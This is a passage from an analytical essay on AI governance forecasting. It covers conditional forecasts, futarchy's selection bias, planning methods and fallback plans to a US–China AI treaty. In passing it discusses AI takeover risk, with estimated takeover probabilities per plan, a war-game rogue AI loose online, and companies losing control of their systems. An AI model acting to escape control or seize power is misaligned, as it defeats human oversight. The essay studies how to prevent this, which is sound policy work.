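P(catastrophe | do(no treaty)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* takes an example of this problem from medicine. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes the vitamin, suggest that it reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

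Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the few standard AI Futures Project war games that ended with an agreement to shut AI down and rebuild it, the reason was a rogue AI already loose on the internet. Someone who only compared these games with the others might conclude that agreements and rogue AIs go together. In the ten or so games that tested Plan A, the organisers imposed an informal deal at the start. These games went much better on average, though some still ended in disaster. They are weak evidence, because there were so few and the people who wrote the plan ran them, but they do address what would follow if the plan were adopted.

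The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Governments capable of agreeing to Plan A may be the ones that would have handled AI fairly well without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of capable governments, which adopt the plan 40% of the time and face a risk of 10% with it and 30% without it. Less capable governments adopt it 2.5% of the time and face risks of 35% and 65%. An observer would then find a 10% chance of adoption, a 15% risk with the plan and a 60% risk without it, as in the first calculation. But the overall risk would be 58% if neither kind of government adopted the plan and 30% if both always did. The plan therefore lowers the risk by 28 points rather than 45, and the campaigners' five points would be worth about 1.4 points of risk rather than 2.25.

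It is unclear whether Kokotajlo's 15% is the risk if someone brought the plan about or the risk in the kind of world where the plan would be adopted. His rule for sorting the story's predictions from its advice suggests the first. But in the story, the public becomes aware of AI and makes it the main issue in a presidential election before the plan is adopted, so the plan begins in a world that already takes the danger seriously. A forecaster can remove the doubt by describing the different possible worlds, giving the risk in each with and without the policy, and averaging over the worlds with the same weights both times.

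### Betting on policies

Some economists hope to get such forecasts from markets. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders think the event has a 30% chance. In a conditional market, everyone gets their money back unless a second event also takes place, whether or not the first one does. In *Conditional Markets*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shows how traders could advise a government on moving troops by betting on whether there will be war if the troops move, and whether there will be war if they stay. Hanson calls governing with such markets "futarchy".

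For the 2029 deal, the earlier table of four futures supplies some illustrative prices. If a contract on "deal and superintelligence before 2035" costs 3 cents and one on "deal" costs 10 cents, traders think superintelligence has a 3/10, or 30%, chance of arriving by then if there is a deal. The corresponding figure without a deal is 63/90, or 70%. A president might read this as advice to sign. (A market on human extinction would not work, because nobody could collect the winnings.)

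But these prices reflect what traders expect alongside a deal, which may differ from what the deal would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the forum user Anders_H, imagines a market on a nuclear attack on the US if Hillary Clinton becomes president. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack, so the price reflects a correlation between the two even though electing Clinton would not cause an attack. Dynomight makes the same point about a market on nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Such an order would be dangerous in itself, but it would also suggest that the president was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things.

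Hanson has known about this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since at least 1999, and thinks markets can avoid it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he explains that it arises when information that comes out after traders set prices affects the decision. If prices already reflect everything the decision-maker knows, traders learn nothing from the decision itself. Hanson therefore wants people with inside information to trade, and the decision-maker to announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders need not worry about what might emerge later.

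*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, works through a case in which market prices would favor keeping a company's chief executive even though the traders' information supports dismissal. Hanson designed it as a worst case. When he varied the relationship between the company's prospects under the two choices, he found that the bias rarely reversed which choice the market favored.

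Dynomight's best counterexample uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, pay $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers before the market closes that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and its buyers will win. If somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A instead and B's buyers will get their money back.

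*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, set up this market for real. The organiser revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. The prices were right by the close, which might seem to save the method, so Dynomight proposed a version that gives traders no warning. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B.

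In this version, the market is as likely to close before the truth comes out as after it. If p is the fair price of a contract on coin B, a buyer wins $1 whenever B is the heads coin, and gets p back if the truth comes out first and B is the tails coin. So

p = 0.59 + (0.5 × 0.41)p, which gives p ≈ 74 cents

That is 15 cents too high, and the error lasts until the decision. Hanson agreed that both versions give badly biased prices and that nobody should rely on them. For the second version, he proposed treating each day as a separate decision, with a market just beforehand on three options: flip A, flip B or wait.

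The bias is probably worst for unlikely policies. A commenter on Dynomight's post imagined a market on cancer treatments, including cutting off the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that tests will show amputation to be the best treatment; otherwise, it would be a terrible one. Traders can safely pay a high price for "the patient recovers if the surgeon amputates", because the surgeon will amputate only if the tests support it, and they get a refund otherwise. A US–China deal with a 10% chance raises a similar problem. If the governments will sign only once engineers have shown that they can monitor chips, forecasts conditional on a deal will be very favorable, but they are little help in predicting what would follow if a president forced a deal through without that technology.

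Dynomight proved that no payment rule can make traders always bid what they believe as long as the organiser cancels bets on the rejected option. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases expect to earn the same amount from any given bid, so the payments give them no reason to bid differently. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that the bias remains when the market itself makes the decision, and that earlier critics had relied on a cause outside the market, such as a trick coin.

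Both sides agree that making some decisions at random would work, as it does in medicine. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide the policy. Traders would bet on what happens in that 1 in 36 case, where the choice of policy gives no information about the world. He has since proposed a less burdensome version in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. This gives good estimates of what happens without the policy, but Hanson acknowledges that estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

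An adviser whose forecast helps the government decide whether to sign a treaty has the same mixed incentives as participants in a market. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the formal results. In 2014 Chen and colleagues showed that advisers have reason to be truthful about every option exactly when the decision-maker gives each option some chance of being chosen at random and weights the adviser's score by the inverse of that chance. If an option with a 5% chance were chosen, the score would be multiplied by 20. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that, when the decision is based on advisers' reports, advisers can be given a reason to be truthful only about how good their recommended option is, so their forecasts for the options they advise against are less reliable.

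No president is going to decide on a treaty with China at random. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* raised a related limit, that randomising helps only with decisions by people who agree to it. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple, for example, can't commit Apple to flip a coin. Hanson's other remedies suit a company board that meets on a known date, but a treaty would emerge from years of secret talks between two governments whose best-informed officials cannot trade in the markets. For treaties, the critics seem right. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, and suggests reading their prices sceptically as one piece of evidence, like statistics on vitamin D. Governments could randomise smaller matters, such as which data centres inspectors visit first, to learn how well inspections catch violations.

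### How two public institutions state their policy conditions

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what bills will cost, publishes a ten-year baseline of federal spending, revenue and deficits that assumes current laws generally stay as they are. The CBO says the baseline is a benchmark for measuring new bills, not a prediction of what will happen. Guessing what Congress will do would draw the office into politics, and if the baseline already included an expected tax cut, the bill that made the cut would appear to cost nothing.

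In January 2001 the CBO's baseline showed surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. A month later President George W. Bush told Congress that Americans had been overcharged and asked for a refund, as though the government already had the money. Congress cut taxes that June. The US then fought two wars, and Congress added a costly drug benefit for older people. Deficits over the ten years totalled about $6 trillion. New laws explain most of the difference, and a weaker economy than the CBO had expected explains part of it. Bush was entitled to use the baseline to ask whether a tax cut was affordable, but he was wrong to treat the surplus as a forecast while proposing to change the laws that the baseline assumed would stay the same.

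The choice of baseline can also change how a policy looks. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, under which many earlier tax cuts would expire. Republican senators preferred to compare it with a future in which those cuts continued, and on that basis the bill would reduce deficits by about half a trillion dollars. Advocates of an AI treaty also have to choose a baseline. Almost any agreement looks good compared with an unrestrained race, but it is harder to show that a treaty would be better than domestic regulation.

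The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, attaches a different condition. Four times a year, its policymakers publish projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Each policymaker assumes "appropriate" monetary policy, meaning the policy that person thinks would best achieve stable prices and high employment. The chart of their interest rate projections, the dot plot, therefore shows where each official thinks rates *should* be if the economy develops as that official expects. It is closer to a set of recommendations than to a forecast, and some of the officials don't have a vote on rates that year.

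Investors often read the Federal Reserve's dot plot of interest rates as a forecast or even a promise. In March 2014 the median dot for the end of 2016 rose from 1.75% to 2.25%, and bond prices fell as investors prepared for faster increases. A remark by Janet Yellen, then the chair, about when increases might begin also moved prices. She told reporters the same day that they should not look to the dots as the committee's main way of talking about policy. At the end of 2016 the actual rate was between 0.5% and 0.75%.

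The Federal Reserve's condition is the closer match for *AI 2040*, because both sets of projections assume that the forecasters' preferred policy is adopted. The officials' projections usually show inflation returning to about 2% within a few years, since officials who assume the right policy expect it to work. A reader should take only limited comfort from this, because it is little evidence of whether the central bank will choose the right policy. The officials have some control over that decision, whereas *AI 2040* comes from people who have no such control over whether Plan A is adopted.

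### The slowdown condition in the November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast depends on the opposite condition, that nobody adopts the favoured policy. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition they put in brackets after the forecast. They don't repeat it in the next sentence, which gives a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, though it presumably applies there too. The title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, also omits it.

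A paragraph later, Lifland and colleagues say it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher trustworthy, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. The post therefore combines a forecast with a recommendation that, if followed, would make the forecast's condition false. This is a sensible way to write a warning, but a reader who remembers only the title could take it as a prediction that the pause will not happen.

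The post's opening summary gives no probability for a slowdown, so it doesn't supply an overall forecast. An invented example shows how one could be worked out. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case a superhuman AI researcher would have a 90% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slowed it down. If progress is slower, the chance is 40%. If nobody could slow AI down, the total would be

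0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

Now suppose that fast progress has a 20% chance of leading to a deliberate slowdown in time, slower progress has only a 5% chance, and after a slowdown the chance of the researcher arriving in 2027 is 20%. The overall chance is then about 61%. The condition changes the forecast by nine points in this example, which is less than the range of the group's own estimates for AGI. Leaving out the condition is a modest error here because governments have so little of 2027 left to act in. Over ten years, the error could be very large.

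The difference between observing no slowdown and preventing one is even smaller. The researcher arrives in 2027 in 68% of the futures in which no slowdown happens, and would arrive that year in 70% of futures if nobody could slow AI down. The first figure is lower because frightening progress is more likely to provoke a slowdown, which excludes some of the early arrivals. The forecast seems to correspond to the second figure, since most of its methods extrapolate current trends.

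The definition of "substantial" matters more. Plan C+ and Amodei's proposed law could each mean a delay of only two or three months, but even that would push a superhuman AI researcher from November 2027 into 2028. The authors could then say that the condition had failed, while a critic could say that the forecast was wrong. To settle this in advance, the authors could name a minimum delay, say who would have to impose it, and give a probability that it will happen by the end of 2027.

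In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes the forecast's 35–65% range without the condition, then summarizes it with "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". The summary also replaces AGI with superintelligence, for which the AI Futures Project has a higher standard, and turns a range that starts at 35% into a plain prediction.

Tadepalli's main objection concerns a different condition. METR's findings about Anthropic are evidence that AI is automating AI research. They do not show that an AI that excels at research will soon match top experts at everything else, which may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance to AGI by the end of that year. If AGI can't come first, the forecaster is also claiming that

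P(AGI by the end of 2027 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 71%

METR's report supports the 70% but has little bearing on the 71%. Someone who accepted all of METR's findings but gave the second step only a 30% chance of happening so quickly would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 21%.

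## Planning for the failure of the favoured policy

If an inspected slowdown by the end of 2029 has only a 3% to 10% chance, anyone who wants one also needs a plan for what to do if it doesn't happen. People with a detailed plan tend to find stories of its failure far-fetched, so asking them to think about what could go wrong achieves little. Military, water and flood-defence planners have developed stricter procedures for identifying how a plan could fail and deciding how to respond.

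### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around 1990. Planners take an existing plan and identify the assumptions each action depends on. They select assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would need major changes if they were false) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail within the planning period). For each one, they choose a signpost, an observable event that would show the assumption failing. They also choose a shaping action, which helps keep the assumption true, and a hedging action, which prepares for it to be false.

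Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, depends on inspectors being able to tell whether a data centre is training a new model. A suitable signpost would be a trial in which outside engineers fail to catch hidden training. A shaping action would be for the US to pay for equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, and to test it in small data centres at home, as Marsh suggests in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. A hedging action would be to draft a cruder deal in which inspectors only check that chips are switched off.

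In 1992 Dewar and Morlie Levin published an application of the method to Army 21, the army's concept of how it would fight several decades later. The Soviet Union, the enemy the army had planned around for forty years, had just collapsed, so it was a good time to examine assumptions.

The method works only if somebody notices the assumption, and assumptions that everybody in the room shares are the hardest to notice. It also doesn't tell planners how likely an assumption is to fail or how much to spend on a hedge. Planners can also find a weakness and ignore it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the officer playing the Americans in a Japanese war game ambushed the Japanese fleet and wrecked it. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

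### Robust Decision Making

Analysts usually try to agree on how likely various futures are and then look for the plan that does best on average. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, reversed this order in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In their method, Robust Decision Making, analysts use a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the unknowns. They mark the futures in which the plan misses its goals, and an algorithm looks for the few conditions those futures share. The planners then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They have to consider likelihood only at the end, when the question is only whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of the change.

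RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's long-term plan became very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. The agency didn't need to abandon the plan, which failed in far fewer futures when the researchers added a rule to monitor supplies and invest more in saving and storing water if supplies ran short.

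The search finds only failures that the model can represent. People also choose the range of each unknown and decide what counts as failure. The share of runs in which a plan fails is not a probability, and neither was the share of climate scenarios that relied on carbon removal. The method is hard to apply to a treaty because nobody has a trustworthy model of Chinese or American politics. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress could help estimate how late a deal could come and still prevent a takeoff, but not whether the governments would sign. A small group could do a rough version by hand, varying five or six conditions and writing down which combinations would ruin the treaty.

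### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

Some plans should change as the world does, and the difficulty is knowing when. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands published a method for this in 2013. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goal, and the earliest date when those conditions could arrive. They then draw a map, rather like a metro map, of the actions that could take over at that point. The map also gives them a deadline:

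latest safe decision date = earliest date the current action could fail − time needed to put the next one in place

They attach a signpost to each switch, along with a trigger value at which it should happen.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from tidal floods used an early form of this approach. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators, and has set out in advance which defences could follow the present ones. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the riverside defences in inner London from 2065 to 2050. It intends to decide by 2040 how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences are ready by 2070.

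London can allow thirty years between the decision and the finished defences because the sea rises slowly and gauges measure it well. AI policy has much less time. Suppose a law to slow AI research takes a year to pass and another six months to enforce. If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in November 2027, Congress would have to start by May 2026. Under that forecast, a planner has to start any hedge that takes more than a few months without waiting for a trigger. Adaptive plans also depend on later governments acting when the trigger is reached, and those governments may prefer to change the trigger.

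### Dividing effort between a treaty and domestic measures

A government or campaign with limited money and attention has to decide how to divide them between its favoured policy and a fallback. In the invented example below, it can put everything into an AI treaty, put everything into domestic measures, or split its effort. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | Treaty adopted | No treaty | Largest regret |
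|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on the treaty | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Domestic measures only | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Split | 80 | 35 | 10 |

The expected value of each option depends on p, the chance that governments adopt the treaty:

all effort on the treaty = 90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p

domestic measures only = 60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p

split = 80p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 45p

Domestic measures and the split are equally good when 40 + 20p = 35 + 45p, which gives p = 20%. The split and the treaty alone are equally good when p = 25/35, or about 71%. So domestic measures are best below 20%, the split is best from 20% to 71%, and the treaty alone is best above that.

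These thresholds can make a disagreement about probabilities unimportant. In the earlier example, the supporter gave a deal an 18% chance and the opponent gave it 2%. Both figures are under 20%, so with these scores both people should choose domestic measures.

Regret is the difference between the chosen option's score and the best score available in the future that happens. If governments adopt the treaty, a planner who chose domestic measures gets 60 instead of 90, a regret of 30. If they don't, a planner who put everything into the treaty gets 10 instead of 40, also a regret of 30. The split has a regret of 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose the split, and can do so without estimating how likely the treaty is to be adopted.

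Expected value is the better guide when a planner can say with some confidence which side of a threshold the probability is on. A range of 3% to 10% is well below 20%, which favours domestic measures. But the scores are guesses too, and small changes in them can move the thresholds. If the split scored 38 without a treaty instead of 35, the lower threshold would fall from 20% to about 9%, which is inside that range. When a small change in a score reverses the answer, or when the people who must agree on a plan can't agree on a probability, regret is a reasonable way to choose. At a 10% chance of adoption, the split's expected value is 2.5 points lower than that of domestic measures, a small loss in exchange for being prepared if a treaty suddenly becomes possible.

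An odd flaw of regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the others, even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of defences against AI attacks that would score 70 without a treaty and 20 with one. The best score without a treaty is now 70, so the split's regret there rises from 5 to 35, while the largest regret for domestic measures stays at 30. Domestic measures now have the smallest maximum regret, although the scores for the original three options have not changed. Regret also doesn't measure how bad an outcome is in itself. A planner whose main concern is the worst case would choose domestic measures from the original table, since they never score below 40.

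The example also treats the chance of a treaty as fixed, although the campaign aims to raise it. The score of 90 has to be an average over treaties that last and treaties that collapse. If a lasting treaty is worth 100 and a collapsed one is worth nothing, the score is 90 if only one treaty in ten collapses, but 70 if three in ten do. Scott Alexander, whose list of Plan A's weak points Hamamoto summarises, thinks the biggest risk is that the deal falls apart, and points out that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

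A treaty that collapsed might be worse than none, because the world would have more chips for a renewed race. Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that computing power under Plan A would grow about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. By Kokotajlo's rough rule, a takeoff that would have taken a year when the deal began would take about five weeks with 2033's computing power. Besides adopting Plan A's safeguards for new data centres, a government could hedge by keeping its domestic limits in force after signing, so that its companies would not be free to race as soon as the treaty ended.

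### Plans D, C, B and S

*AI 2040* includes shorter stories about what the US might do instead of Plan A. In Plan D, companies race to superintelligence at close to full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. According to Hamamoto, the authors call this plan "atrocious". They expect the companies to lose control of their AI systems, and think even obedient systems would tempt a chief executive or president to seize power. They also fear other countries would go to war to avoid being dominated.

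In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and tries to negotiate with China, but won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The leading company grudgingly pauses when it is about to automate its research. After a few months its competitors have caught up and it starts again, setting aside a fifth of its computing power for safety. In Plan C+, domestic law imposes the slowdown, so safety doesn't depend on one company's goodwill.

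In Plan B, the president begins by merging the main American AI projects into one and forming a coalition against countries that won't join. The US tries to slow China down, first with cyberattacks and later with physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

Under Plan S, the US and China agree to stop developing more powerful AI indefinitely. They track chips and ban research into better algorithms, while existing models stay in use. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and secret projects progress at a tenth of the old speed or less.

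Eli Lifland estimated how most of these plans would turn out if the US attempted them from early 2029. In the table, takeoff means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspected slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
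| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company slows down | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but they give a rough idea of how much a fallback would help. By these estimates, replacing Plan D with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, and replacing it with Plan C+ raises it by 20. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore do as much good as a campaign for Plan A if it shifted about 2.4 times as much probability away from the race. That seems achievable, because the head of Anthropic has already proposed legislation similar to Plan C+, and the United States can pass it without China's agreement.

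The fallbacks have had less scrutiny than the main plan, which takes up most of the 90 pages. In *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, the AI Futures Project admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and wants people to write rival plans as scenarios.

### When the authors would switch plans

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a government could choose Plan B, C or D from the start, or try to negotiate and fall back on one of them if the talks failed. In the group's short scenarios, the talks fail because the US refuses to let China verify US compliance. An American planner who thinks this is the most likely reason for failure should work on verification, for example by finding out which parts of a data centre foreign inspectors could see without learning company secrets.

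The authors' choice between Plans A and S depends on how long they expect a deal to last. Hamamoto reports that they are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. But they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade, and the race to restart with less safety research done, because researchers would have had only older models to study. Someone who expected a shutdown to last, or who thought that making superintelligence safe would take many decades, would have good reason to prefer Plan S.

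The biggest change in the authors' thinking is that Kokotajlo now wants domestic regulation first, then a deal like Plan A if China races ahead. He gave 80,000 Hours a tentative example of a first step. AI companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, and the government could require them to use 80% for serving customers. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that the share for AI research should fall to something like 10%.

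AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, develops this into four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable. Another would reserve perhaps 70% of companies' computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The most ambitious would cap the risk each company is creating, as estimated by outside assessors.

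The post also gives conditions for changing course. The group is confident that strict limits should begin roughly when an automated coder arrives. Its members' median dates for that ranged from 2027 to 2030, and some already favoured strict limits in August. If China regulated its own companies, the US could tighten its limits to match. If China was about to take the lead, the US could speed up again.

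That last condition is the weakest part of the proposal. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Both figures are uncertain, and companies that want to end the limits would have an incentive to exaggerate China's progress. Lifting the limits would also speed up US development just as AI became most dangerous. If the president had to offer China a deal before lifting them, evidence of China's progress would lead to negotiations before a race.

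Domestic limits are a hedge because they reduce the risk if there is no deal. If Kokotajlo is right that they would make China more receptive to a deal, they are also a shaping action. The payoff table leaves out this effect because it lists the treaty and domestic measures as competing options. In that table, someone who spent everything on domestic measures would still get a payoff of 60 if governments adopted a treaty, and the limits might be part of the reason they adopted it.

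*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a more cautious hedge, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. This has little downside if AI turns out to be manageable. But a government that has trained its inspectors and written its rules still has to decide to use them, and in a short takeoff it may have only weeks to decide.

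### Greenblatt's plans and political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research and a co-author of *AI 2040*, had already labelled plans A to D in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which ranks them by how much political will they need. Plan A needs enough for a strong international agreement and a slowdown of perhaps ten years. Plan B needs the US government to treat its companies' lead as a top national security priority, which gains one to three years. Plan C needs only a leading company that is willing to use a lead of some months for safety. In Plan D the company isn't willing, and ten to thirty concerned employees do what they can with a few percent of its computing power.

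This ranking treats political will largely as a given and focuses on what people should do with the amount they have, which makes it useful for planning fallbacks. For example, an employee at a company in a Plan D world can decide which safety experiments to run first, even though they can't sign a treaty.

Greenblatt gave Plan A a 5% chance, Plan B 10%, Plan C 25% and Plan D 45%, and left 15% for a Plan E with even less concern for safety. In the estimates for *AI 2040*, Greenblatt's figure for Plan D is 28%. The two Plan D figures are not directly comparable, because the definitions changed in between. The letters also shifted, so "Burn the lead", which was another name for Plan B in Marsh's post, is the name of Plan C in *AI 2040*.

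The 2025 post put the risk of an AI takeover at 45% under Plan D, 20% under Plan C and 7% under Plan A. Moving from Plan D to Plan C would therefore remove 25 percentage points of risk, and going on to Plan A would remove only 13 more. Kokotajlo's estimates, inferred from Hamamoto's figures, are about 90% under Plan D, 70% under Plan C and no more than 30% under Plan A, so most of the benefit would come from the last step. The two researchers disagree mainly about how much safety work a few months can achieve. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt should put a good deal of effort into making companies more careful, while someone who agrees with Kokotajlo has more reason to keep working on an unlikely treaty.

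Other planners prefer to compare strategies by how many things have to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that examines what each of four possible futures would need to end well. Barnett and Scher favour building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it, which, according to the post, depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is a useful check, but a plan that depends on five likely conditions can still have a better chance than a plan that depends on one very unlikely one.

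### Four signposts for a treaty campaign

Plans other than *AI 2040* also need a way out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which analyses a government-run race to AGI, recommends keeping the ability to turn back if the evidence suggests that nobody can build AGI safely. That promise is credible only if planners say in advance what evidence would make them turn back. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tying a set response, such as a halt to development, to each of several measurable levels of ability, such as an AI being able to copy itself without help.

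Signposts for a policy work the same way. The following signposts are for an American group dividing its effort between a treaty and domestic measures. Their dates and thresholds are illustrative.

| Signpost | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has passed no limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research | 30 June 2027 | Turn to state laws, existing federal powers and an agreement among the companies |
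| In a trial at a working data centre, outside engineers fail to detect hidden training | 30 September 2027 | Redraft the treaty so that inspectors only have to check that chips are switched off |
| The US and China have signed no joint text on testing AI systems | 31 December 2027 | Move most treaty staff to domestic measures, and keep a small team ready in case an accident changes minds |
| An outside evaluator estimates that AI is making a leading company's research progress at least three times as fast | End of every quarter, from March 2027 | Call for an immediate pause in training, whatever the other signposts show |

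The group should judge the signpost on Congress against where things stood at the start. According to ARI (2026), by August three states had passed laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. The federal government was regularly preventing companies from releasing models, on unspecified criteria. So the group shouldn't count another state law or blueprint as progress. For the signpost to be met, it should require a limit on AI research itself, since a company can obey a ban on releasing a model and still use that model to build the next one.

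The joint text is worth watching for because it could change what the group should do. In the earlier example, a text by the end of 2027 raised the chance of a deal from 10% to 25%, and its absence lowered the chance to about 5%. The payoff table's lower threshold is 20%, so the split is best with a text and domestic measures are best without one. A meeting between diplomats that raised the chance from 10% to 12% would make news, but it wouldn't be a useful signpost because the group would do the same thing whether or not the meeting happened.

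The last signpost has no single date because a superhuman AI researcher could arrive before the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was already multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by about 1.7, so a threshold of three leaves some room, though perhaps not much. The measurement is also rough, and the evaluator depends on companies for its data. A false alarm would delay the companies' training by a few weeks, whereas a missed warning might leave nobody able to call for a pause. This justifies a fairly low threshold, as long as the pause is short and easy to reverse.

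Someone also has to be responsible for checking each signpost, preferably a person whose job doesn't depend on the treaty. By December 2027 the treaty team will have spent a year on its proposal and will probably find a good reason to wait until March.

### Whether a fallback weakens commitment

Campaigners often object that preparing for failure makes it more likely. Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman found some support for this in experiments published in 2016. Participants could earn a reward, such as a free snack, by unscrambling sentences well. Those who had first thought of other ways to get free food did worse, apparently because they wanted the reward less. Members of a treaty campaign might work less hard if they believe domestic regulation would be nearly as good.

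Two governments have to agree to a treaty, so its success depends much less on its supporters' effort than success at a sentence puzzle depends on the participant's. In the payoff table, splitting the effort has an expected value of 39.5 if it gives the treaty a 10% chance. Putting everything into the treaty is better only if that raises the chance above about 37%. It is hard to believe that a campaign could nearly quadruple the treaty's chance by refusing to think about failure.

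Politicians are a more serious concern than campaigners, because a mild domestic law may satisfy them. A campaign can reduce this risk by choosing fallbacks that a treaty would need anyway. Marsh recommends a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them. The registry would help the US enforce its own rules, and American and Chinese officials could later check their registries against each other.

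Fallbacks also affect bargaining with the other side, and can help or hurt the chances of a deal. Marsh points out that if the US becomes better able to win a race, China has more reason to want a deal, but the US has less. The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows both effects. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived, then signed the treaty four years later. NATO's supporters credit the missiles for the treaty, while others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Preparing the fallback did not prevent the treaty, but it made several of the intervening years more dangerous.

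The objection applies most strongly to Plan B. Preparations to sabotage Chinese data centres would probably leak, and China would then have good reason to see an American proposal for mutual inspections as a way to choose targets. Domestic limits on AI research, by contrast, do China no harm and may reassure it.

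## Publishing a scenario and checking it later

Once someone publishes a scenario, others quote, summarise and build on it, and many of them drop the label identifying what kind of claim it was. Most AI scenarios are too recent for anyone to have watched this happen over decades. Two cases from climate and energy research are old enough to follow from beginning to end.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

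In 2011 climate researchers published four emissions pathways so that modelling groups could run the same experiments. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the Earth would be absorbing by 2100. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world with a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress, "in absence of climate change policies". In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. The IPCC's best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century.

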